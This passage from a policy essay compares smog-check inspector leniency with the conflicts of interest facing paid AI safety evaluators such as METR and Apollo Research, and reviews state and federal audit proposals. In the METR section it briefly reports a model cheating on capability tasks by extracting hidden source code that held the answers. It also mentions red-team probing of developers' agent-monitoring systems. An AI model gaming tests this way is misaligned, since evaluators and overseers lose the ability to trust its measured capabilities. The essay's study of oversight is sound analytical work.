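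The bureau estimates that cutting roadside failures to the rate recorded at stations would prevent 44 tons a day of nitrogen oxide and reactive organic gas emissions, which form smog. That is about 12% of the total from the state's light vehicles. A 2009 study estimated 70 tons, but it used tailpipe readings and the bureau now uses a computer model, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much has changed.

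### Undercover cars and licence penalties

Statistics can point to a suspicious station, and an undercover visit can produce evidence that a court will understand. Each visit requires a car with a planted defect, a driver the station won't recognise, and staff to document the car before and after. This costs far more than running a calculation, so it makes sense to send most of these cars to stations with low statistical scores and a few to stations chosen at random. The random visits help deter stations that have learned to game their scores.

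New York carried out nearly 7,000 overt and covert audits in 2010, which led to 66 licence revocations and 109 suspensions. The state has about 10,000 stations, so roughly 0.7% of them lost their licences. At that rate, the garage at the start of this section, which has $200,000 to lose, faces an expected penalty of about $1,300, much less than the $10,000 it gains from leniency.

However, the calculation assumes that every station is equally likely to lose its licence. If only a tenth were lenient and officials punished only those, a lenient station would have a 6.6% chance of losing its licence and an expected penalty of about $13,000. Enforcement that is enough to deter leniency while it is rare can therefore be too little once it is common. A regulator that has let leniency spread may need much heavier enforcement for a time to bring it back under control.

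California increasingly builds cases against inspectors from inspection data alone, without sending in an undercover car. The state filed 555 such cases in 2017, and revocations peaked at 342 in 2019. In 2025 it filed 115 cases, revoked 92 licences, suspended 3 and put 11 on probation. Over ten years, 1,534 cases led to 1,356 revocations. The heaviest enforcement coincided with part of the fall in roadside failures, though that doesn't prove enforcement caused it.

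The 92 revocations equal just over 1% of the number of stations. These figures leave out cases that began with undercover cars or came from other agencies. The bureau warns that fewer filings don't mean less fraud, because the number also depends on its staff and the complexity of the evidence. For every case it files, dozens more may still be in development.

Revocations peaked two years after filings did, which suggests how slowly the penalty can arrive. In 2026, the bureau accused one station of using other cars' data to pass 15 cars in early 2024. A station can keep earning money from leniency while the state prepares its case, and an owner who expects to sell or close within two years may not care about losing the licence. Faster temporary suspensions would help, if stations can appeal quickly. A deposit that owners forfeit for proven fraud would also deter those with no long-term business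 to protect.

Simple fraud still happens despite these penalties. CollisionWeek's *California Bureau of Automotive Repair Suspends Third Los Angeles Repair Dealer* (2026) reports that a judge suspended the licence of the firm Industry Smog in September 2026. The bureau had found that the firm skipped the required inspections when it issued 15 safety certificates for rebuilt cars that insurers had written off. The case is not evidence about emissions tests, but the incentives are similar, since the owner can't register the car without a certificate.

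### Why weekly visits did not prevent leniency in Chile

Officials in Chile visit each station about once a week without warning. The transport ministry evaluates these officials and rotates them so that they don't form long relationships with the stations. By 2024 every station also sent its results to the ministry automatically. Yet Barahona and colleagues found that pass rates rose sharply when a new competitor opened.

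Officials visited often but mostly checked the wrong things. They looked at whether the machines worked and were properly calibrated, and whether the station was clean and had the right signs. They also followed some cars through the whole inspection, but even on an unannounced visit, an inspector can see the official, do an honest test, and do a lenient one an hour later. An undercover customer is much more likely to get the same test as ordinary customers.

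In about ten years, the ministry's officials wrote more than 76,000 visit reports, but it cancelled only three contracts over certificates issued without inspections, or about one per 25,000 visits. More visits of the same kind would have done little to change the deterrence condition, because each had such a small chance of leading to a serious penalty. The ministry could also issue warnings and fines, but Barahona and colleagues doubt that it could credibly threaten anything worse than cancelling a contract.

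They also argue that cheating becomes safer when rivals cheat too. If one of two stations in a town passes far more cars than the other, officials know which one to investigate, but if both pass too many, neither stands out. Blame may also be harder to assign when everyone cheats.

This can keep a market lenient even under enforcement that would stop honest stations from starting to cheat. In the earlier game between two stations, honesty was always more profitable when cheating cost 0.25 per car. Suppose instead that cheating costs 0.25 when only one station cheats but 0.125 when both do. If both stations are honest, neither has a reason to change, because cheating alone would cut its profit from 0.30 to 0.23. But if both are lenient, each earns about 0.24 and would earn only 0.20 if it alone became honest.

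The ministry could use its raw emissions readings to find the most suspicious stations nationwide, and send undercover cars even to those that look normal compared with their local rivals.

### Tests that leave less to the inspector

On-board diagnostic tests leave inspectors less discretion, but New York's results for older cars suggest that the tests work less well where the rules allow more incomplete monitors. Tightening those rules has few drawbacks, although some owners will have to drive for a few more days before their cars are ready to test.

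Sending results straight from the testing machine to the state stops inspectors from typing in false readings, but they can still test a different car in its place. They can also buy simulators that imitate a healthy car's computer. Better data can expose some of this fraud. The 2026 report from the Bureau of Automotive Repair recommends adding a check for "reasonable test duration" to the next version of California's equipment. A full inspection often takes 20 minutes or more, so a station that regularly finishes in five is probably skipping something. An inspector can defeat the check by waiting, but will then have time for fewer customers.

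Cameras can record which car was at the station, but they deter fraud only if someone compares the recording with the registration. A regulator could do this for a random sample of tests and for every test that looks suspicious in the data. A recording also makes it easier to prove a case later. Cameras are less useful against an inspector who tests the right car but clears its fault codes or overlooks a missing part.

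Some programmes go further and remove the inspector. Maryland, Ohio, Oregon and Washington, D.C. let owners plug their cars into a self-service kiosk at any hour, while a camera records the test. This removes the inspector's incentive to pass cars to keep customers, but owners have an even stronger reason to cheat than inspectors do, and could connect a different car or a simulator. California, Nevada and Oregon also allow some cars to send their diagnostic data remotely, which can reveal a fault soon after it appears rather than up to two years later. California limits its scheme to government fleets, whose managers probably have less to gain from cheating than private owners do.

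None of these changes helps much with cars that are too old for the on-board test. California's legislature has authorised the bureau to set up a contracted network for cars from model year 1995 and earlier, and the bureau is consulting on the design. It expects the network to reduce three kinds of fraud, including the use of donor cars in tailpipe tests. Limiting the network to old cars would protect most garages' business while covering the cars whose tests are easiest to fake. But if the state licensed several contractors and let owners choose among them, the contractors could also compete for customers by being lenient.

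### Measuring cars on the road

Remote sensing lets a regulator measure exhaust without stopping cars. A device beside the road shines infrared light or a laser through the exhaust of passing cars and estimates pollutant levels from how much light gets through. At least eight states use it in their inspection programmes, including Colorado, Texas and Virginia. Some excuse cars with clean readings from their next inspection, and others call in cars with dirty ones.

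Remote sensing is quick and cheap per car, but each reading captures only a moment. A clean car may give a high reading because it is accelerating hard or has a cold engine, so states don't usually fail a car on this evidence alone. The Riverside reviewers suggested that California match remote readings to the stations that had passed the cars. The bureau replied that remote sensing would have limited value in its roadside programme, and that it preferred to recruit cars for more thorough laboratory tests.

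The bureau's objection applies more to judging a car than to judging a station. If a single reading is typically off by 100 units, the average of 400 independent readings is typically off by only 5. A regulator could compare the cars each station inspected with similar cars that drove past the same device, which would also account for a steep road or cold weather. Lenient stations should stand out even though single readings are unreliable. This would be much faster than waiting two years for a follow-up score, and inspectors couldn't influence the result with a donor car.

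This method would still have gaps. A device that measures exhaust will miss many fuel vapour leaks, and a fault can switch on the warning light before the sensor can detect dirtier exhaust. Small stations may have too few customers who drive past the sensor to judge reliably. Owners who tamper with their cars after an honest pass would also make the station look worse, although this should affect most stations about equally.

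Officials' roadside tests cover more kinds of fault, but California does only about 35,000 in two years, or roughly four per station, which is far too few to score stations individually. The tests are better suited to setting expected failure rates for the whole state, and California could then rank stations using remote sensing and follow-up scores. It could also learn more from drivers who refuse a roadside test. The Riverside reviewers suggested that staff at least look at whether the "check engine" light is on, which would take a few seconds and show whether the tests are missing dirty cars because their drivers refuse.

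## Who hires and pays AI evaluators

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, and an AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices. A car owner must get a pass from an inspector, but no American law yet in force requires a developer to hire an evaluator. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who founded a nonprofit institute and calls for independent safety audits, told Fortune (2026) that developers "kind of write their own rules".

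California comes closest to requiring third-party evaluation. Its law makes large developers publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide to the state laws, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this a policy commitment that developers describe for themselves, not a duty to be audited. A developer that wants an evaluation therefore finds an evaluator and negotiates the terms.

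Two well-known evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, publish some of their terms. METR refuses payment from developers, while Apollo generally asks for it.

### METR

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves). It gets most of its income from donors, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can evidently pay its staff without charging developers.

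METR does accept free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the chunks of text by which developers measure and charge for use. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that fell out with METR could withdraw something METR would otherwise have to buy.

Access to unreleased models is harder to replace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can test a closed model after its release, but only the developer can supply one that is unreleased or has had its safeguards removed.

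METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR an ordinary and a "railfree" version of the model, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. Both sides informally understood that this review would cover only confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

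METR also relied on OpenAI for some of the evidence, and refusing a fee doesn't remove this kind of dependence. METR tried to measure how long a software task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

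METR got better terms for a wider exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

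Any of the companies could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so if a fifth company had joined and left, readers would not know. The companies could redact that information too, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

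METR has also published a plainly unfavourable finding. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, and it kept working with METR after the criticism was published. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and in October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. This is only one developer, and others may respond differently to public criticism.

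METR also helps developers with their defences. In March, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A commercial firm would charge for this work as consultancy. An Anthropic employee had proposed the first exercise, so here too the developer helped choose its examiner.

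### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge. Its policy is to ask clients to pay fair market value, as set out in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo wants evaluation to grow into an industry like larger, established ones, and argues that evaluators should be fairly paid until better mechanisms exist.

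Apollo has rules to limit the conflict this creates. It refuses work if payment depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its findings. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer has to stay out of that developer's evaluation.

A job advertisement from Apollo Research describes evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks" on models from the major developers Apollo works with. An evaluator with such regular work has future contracts to think about each time it reports.

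Apollo Research's publishing rules leave a lot to its judgement. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify any reduction. Apollo says this is for security, since some findings could help people do harm. It promises accuracy in what it publishes, but the rules include no promise to publish every evaluation and nothing on whether a client can block publication.

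In January 2026, Apollo changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) explains that demand for its evaluations was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It raised money from outside investors and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. It is offering these first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which include the developers whose models it evaluates.

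Apollo could therefore end up evaluating a developer's models while selling it software. Apollo's published conflict rules predate the change and cover grants and investments, but not product sales. Apollo says these are only some details of its internal policy, so it may have a stricter rule for such sales. It has also reserved two current or future board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. In January the board had three seats, including one mission seat, first held by Daniel Kokotajlo.

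### Government testers

Governments also test models, and some pay private evaluators. The British government's AI Security Institute funds METR and works with it. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law, pays METR for technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks, under a contract METR describes as a small part of its income. This government money doesn't depend on pleasing a developer, although a government can have its own reasons to prefer one result to another.

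In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing body within the Department of Commerce. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a government review of new frontier (most advanced) models. Latham & Watkins describe the review as voluntary, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that developers have less choice than that. It says that a Senate bill requiring government approval before any advanced model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

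A developer that submits to a government review can't take its model to a rival reviewer instead. But private evaluators are likely to get more work soon. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### The Illinois audit rule

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires an annual audit of each developer that had revenue over $500 million in the previous year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

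The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose its auditor. The version the state Senate first passed requires the developer to "annually retain a third party" and allows it to pay that auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the audit's result. It also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins describe the same terms in the enacted law.

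The auditor needs no licence, but it must show "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may be hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint for federal rules, argues that third-party audits of this kind rely on methods that do not yet exist.

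The Senate text does not define "independent" or "financial interest". A shareholding would clearly be a financial interest, but it is less clear whether selling the developer monitoring software or depending on its free tokens would be one. The law also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or require a waiting period before the auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer. It allows audit staff to have conflicts of interest if the report discloses them.

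Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Ordinary audit firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. The firm advises developers to start looking now and suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the work by 2028.

The auditor will have a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls.

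Only the developer has a duty to pass the report on. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe in general terms what it removed and why. The Illinois General Assembly gave officials a right to request the report "with redactions", but no explicit right to see the full version. An official who suspects a developer of using redactions to hide bad news may therefore have to find another way to check.

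Illinois could have collected audit fees from large developers and appointed the auditors itself, instead of letting developers choose the auditors they pay. The same law lets the state charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering it.

### Federal proposals

Members of Congress and one developer have proposed federal rules that would assign these powers differently. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license private auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the bill relies on private evaluators who register with the Department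 of Commerce. These evaluators would not need a licence, which is a stricter requirement than registration, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these proposals is law. The table compares them with the Illinois rule and current practice.

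| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who licenses | What follows an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work with developers | METR and the developer agree | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Nobody | METR may publish it, within the terms agreed |
| Apollo's contracts | Apollo and the developer agree | The developer | Nobody | Apollo may publish it, depending on security and the contract |
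| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general can sue over violations |
| Anthropic's draft | Presumably the developer | The developer may pay | Nobody, but evaluators register | The evaluator reports an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer | CAISI | CAISI receives the report, and the auditor can refer violations to attorneys general |
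| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Presumably the government | Not needed for government staff | Civil penalties for violations, and emergency power to stop a dangerous model |

Three of the four legal schemes let the developer choose its evaluator, and differ mainly in what else constrains the evaluator. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for a material failure of independence, obsolete methods or breaking the rules. The auditor would send its reports to CAISI, so CAISI would not have to rely on the developer for them, and state attorneys general could request them too. The draft would protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited, so an auditor that missed a danger would be at greater risk of action by CAISI than by the victims.

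The licensed auditors would have a broader job than those in Illinois. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements, one of which is to follow its own safety framework. The developer writes that framework and sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that sets undemanding thresholds can get a clean audit by keeping to them. Under the federal draft, the auditor would also judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

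The penalties differ even more. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The federal draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules on frameworks and transparency, and attorneys general could ask a court to order the developer to stop.

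Anthropic's draft has a much higher threshold for government action. According to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc notes that the government would have to prove the imminent risk in court. Illinois uses the same two numbers to define the catastrophic risks a developer must plan for, rather than to determine when the government can step in.

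In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has defended the draft as sensible policies that it has openly advocated since June. After the criticism, it agreed to revise the part that would override some state laws, saying that part was not precise enough.

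The bills now before Congress or in public draft give the government a larger role. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits and set stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors have since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious bills. The other two are the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, the Senate bill that would require approval before release. All three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models.

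The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from the use of hired auditors, because its evaluators would work for the government. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, giving developers a financial reason to want accurate evaluations. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the emergency power to stop a model as "targeted", for cases of serious and immediate danger. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it now, they would begin after the first Illinois audits are due.

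Some developers could then face both systems. The Great American AI Act draft would, for three years, override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, probably including Illinois's audit rule, but the three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires independent third-party audits at least roughly equivalent to those Illinois requires. If Illinois officials decided that government evaluators did not count as third-party auditors, a developer with federal evaluators in its offices would still have to hire a private auditor every year.

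## How far the inspection evidence applies to AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is lenient if it reports less risk than its evidence supports. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Studies of car inspection show which arrangements make leniency profitable, and AI evaluators work under several of them, but we can't use these studies to estimate how often AI evaluators are lenient.

### Why the evidence might carry over

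A developer that hires an AI evaluator is in much the same position as a car owner. It chooses and usually pays the evaluator, can hire a different one next time, and gains from a favourable report. That gain could include legal protection. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has created a pilot that can approve up to five certifying organisations, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court without entirely shielding them from liability. The developer also bears only part of the harm from a bad model. If someone uses one in a cyberattack, most of the damage falls on the victims.

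Illinois will forbid audit fees that depend on the result. Evidence from car inspection suggests that this rule is too weak on its own. New York's garages charged the same whether a car passed or failed, but they could still lose repeat customers by failing cars. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI auditors, who may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings even if their fee is fixed.

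Access gives developers influence even over evaluators that refuse their money, as METR does. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence evaluators. Its check on employment also misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the invented example of an evaluator who is halfway through an evaluation when the developer offers to quadruple his salary.

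These are ways a developer could influence an evaluator, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a report. Some personal ties could make an evaluator harsher. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing the risks of AI. Someone who joined the field out of fear of AI might overstate a danger, whereas a garage has little reason to fail a clean car if the owner will take the repair elsewhere.

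New laws could make leniency more tempting by bringing new firms into the market. Bennett and colleagues found that in New York, pass rates rose more with each nearby rival at new stations than at established ones. An audit firm entering the AI market in 2028 will also need its first clients, and will have less reputation to lose than METR.

### Why it might not

Much of an AI evaluation's value depends on who carried it out, whereas a valid smog certificate is worth the same whichever garage issued it. A developer gains little from a favourable report by a firm that nobody trusts, so an evaluator caught being lenient could lose every client at once.

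This argument works better for voluntary evaluations than for compulsory ones. A developer that volunteers for an evaluation wants to convince someone, so it needs a respected evaluator. Once a law requires an annual audit by any competent firm, the audit becomes more like a smog certificate, because a developer that only wants to comply can hire the least demanding firm that qualifies. A compulsory audit can also achieve little even when the auditor isn't lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which seems to have required audits too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

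Developers may also want to know the truth about their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of its member companies, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, provide independent methods and add expertise. But a developer's wish to find faults protects the public less when the faults would mainly harm other people. Chilean drivers may have repaired bad brakes even after a lenient pass, because bad brakes endanger the driver. A developer has a similar reason to fix a weakness that would let someone steal its models. It has less reason to fix one that mainly endangers strangers, just as a driver has less reason to fix a broken catalytic converter. A developer that commissions a frank assessment for its own use can also still prefer that the published one be mild.

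AI evaluators have fewer clients than emissions inspectors, and more people watch their work. California's stations test millions of cars a year, while METR lists only 15 model evaluations since 2023. Journalists and rival researchers can read each published report closely, which nobody does with a smog certificate. But having few clients makes losing one more damaging. An evaluator with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, while a garage can survive losing one driver.

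Most AI evaluations also don't end in a simple pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators differ in the threats they consider and how they score results, and often don't say what would count as passing. That makes a pass harder to buy but leniency harder to detect. An evaluator can choose an easier test, spend less time looking for failures or describe a worrying result mildly, and there is no legal limit to compare the result with. An Illinois auditor's verdict on whether a developer has complied with the law will be closer to a pass or fail.

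The inspection evidence therefore applies best to audits that the law requires and the developer pays for. It applies least to research by organisations that have other income and can test models without the developer's permission. Someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, writes in the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence.

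### The case for competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes competition among private regulators as part of the solution. Under this scheme, the government decides what result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, but may choose which and may switch. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market.

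Hadfield and Clark's main argument is that investors would fund better tests if developers had to buy regulation. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on ways to control it. Hadfield and Clark think governments are badly placed to fill the gap, because they struggle to hire the right engineers and aren't designed to take the financial risks that new technology needs. Leaving the work to developers or industry bodies would let unelected people settle political questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, while licensing keeps those decisions with the government. The government also has perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator has a reason to expose rivals that cheat.

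Hadfield and Clark say the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that failed to deliver the required result would lose their licence. This holds only if the government can measure quality. California's smog-check market works much like their proposal. Car owners may choose among private stations, and a state agency scores the stations on results. The state can check the stations' work by testing cars at the roadside, yet it still estimates that they wrongly pass some dirty cars.

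Measuring results would be much harder for Hadfield and Clark's example, the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A government can't grade a private regulator by counting attacks, since it hopes there will be none. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts judge whether each regulator's tests justify high confidence that a model is safe. Those experts would be judging the regulator's methods, and a regulator with good methods can still apply them leniently to a client it wants to keep.

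Hadfield and Clark also want switching to be fairly easy, so that regulators have to keep improving. In car inspection, the owner's power over the inspector comes from easy switching. They warn that private regulators could help developers cheat, and cite past cases of weak oversight, such as the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded aviation regulator that largely left certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to the manufacturer. They also accept that a market with only two or three developers may be too small to support competing regulators.

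*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their scheme and adds protections against personal conflicts of interest. Staff might have to sell their shares in developers, people who had recently worked in the industry could not sit on a regulator's board, and the law could cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would help with the problems Bak-Coleman describes, but the firm itself would still want its contract renewed.

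Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. Some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from private auditing. They want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. But they are uneasy about letting developers pay, because auditing could become "rubber stamping" if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They list several, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

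The best argument for developer-paid audits is that they can start now. A developer can sign a contract next week, while a levy requires a law or an agreement among rivals. That is a good reason to accept developer-paid audits for a few years, but they may be hard to replace once a profitable industry depends on them.

The Institute for Law and AI's alternative would require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that must pay for the damage has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment, but only of losses it might have to cover. For a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, the insurer has little more reason than the developer to pay for a careful test.

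### Two closer comparisons

Credit rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more than garages do. They have large corporate clients, sell their judgement under their own names and depend on their reputations. They earn most of their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate, and those companies prefer high ratings because they make borrowing cheaper.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to challenge Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the two older agencies' ratings changed across industries.

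Where Fitch's share was larger, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default. In one estimate, where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

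Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth in an industry and that industry's profits or demand for debt, which makes it less likely that Fitch grew fastest where ratings were about to rise anyway. The results also held when they used a prediction of Fitch's later share based only on its 1995 share. The older agencies gave slightly lower ratings to the bonds that Fitch also rated, so Fitch had not simply picked the strongest companies. The evidence comes from the growth of a single firm, but it is consistent across three measures.

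Becker and Milbourn think the cause was that a good reputation became less valuable. A strict agency gives up some business now to win more later. A new rival takes part of that later business, so strictness earns the agency less. Mistakes are also slow to show, because agencies may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures. Rating agencies sold credibility, and one of them said its reputation mattered more than revenue. Their example weakens the argument that AI evaluators will stay honest because they sell credibility too.

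AI developers can also refuse to let an evaluator see an unreleased model. Bond issuers, by contrast, couldn't avoid a bad rating by refusing to hire Moody's or Standard & Poor's, because the two agencies rated essentially all American corporate bonds sold to the public, whether or not the issuer paid.

Competition does not always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered a market that previously had only one agency. The two Chilean towns that gained a first rival would suggest the opposite. Becker and Milbourn also cite evidence that competition improves the work of analysts who forecast company earnings. The investors who use these forecasts pay the analysts indirectly, and the predictions are short-term, so they soon prove right or wrong.

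Competition is therefore more likely to improve AI evaluators' claims when people can check them quickly. If an evaluator says a model can't complete a certain task, users may prove it wrong within weeks of release. But a judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely may go untested for years, and a lenient evaluator could win a lot of business in the meantime.

European vehicle approval is the other close comparison. A laboratory must test each new car model before the manufacturer can sell it, and a car approved in one European Union country can be sold in all of them. AutoInformed's *Swedish Government Leaves Vehicle Inspection Intervals Intact* explains that in most countries the manufacturers paid the laboratories directly, which the European Commission thought could compromise the laboratories' independence. The Commission proposed to end these direct payments, require regular independent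 audits of the laboratories, spot-check cars already on the road, and give itself the power to suspend lax laboratories and fine manufacturers.

The Commission's proposal shows that a regulator with long experience of the arrangement no longer trusted it, but it doesn't measure how lenient the laboratories had been. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 was a separate problem, because software in the company's diesel cars recognised the official test and cut emissions only while it lasted, so even an honest laboratory would have passed the cars.

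### What an honest report could cost

An invented example shows how strong the pressure on an AI evaluator could be. A developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and the next contract will last three years, so renewal is worth $6 million. The chance of renewal is 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.6 after an adverse one. An adverse report therefore reduces the evaluator's expected revenue by 0.3 × $6 million, or $1.8 million.

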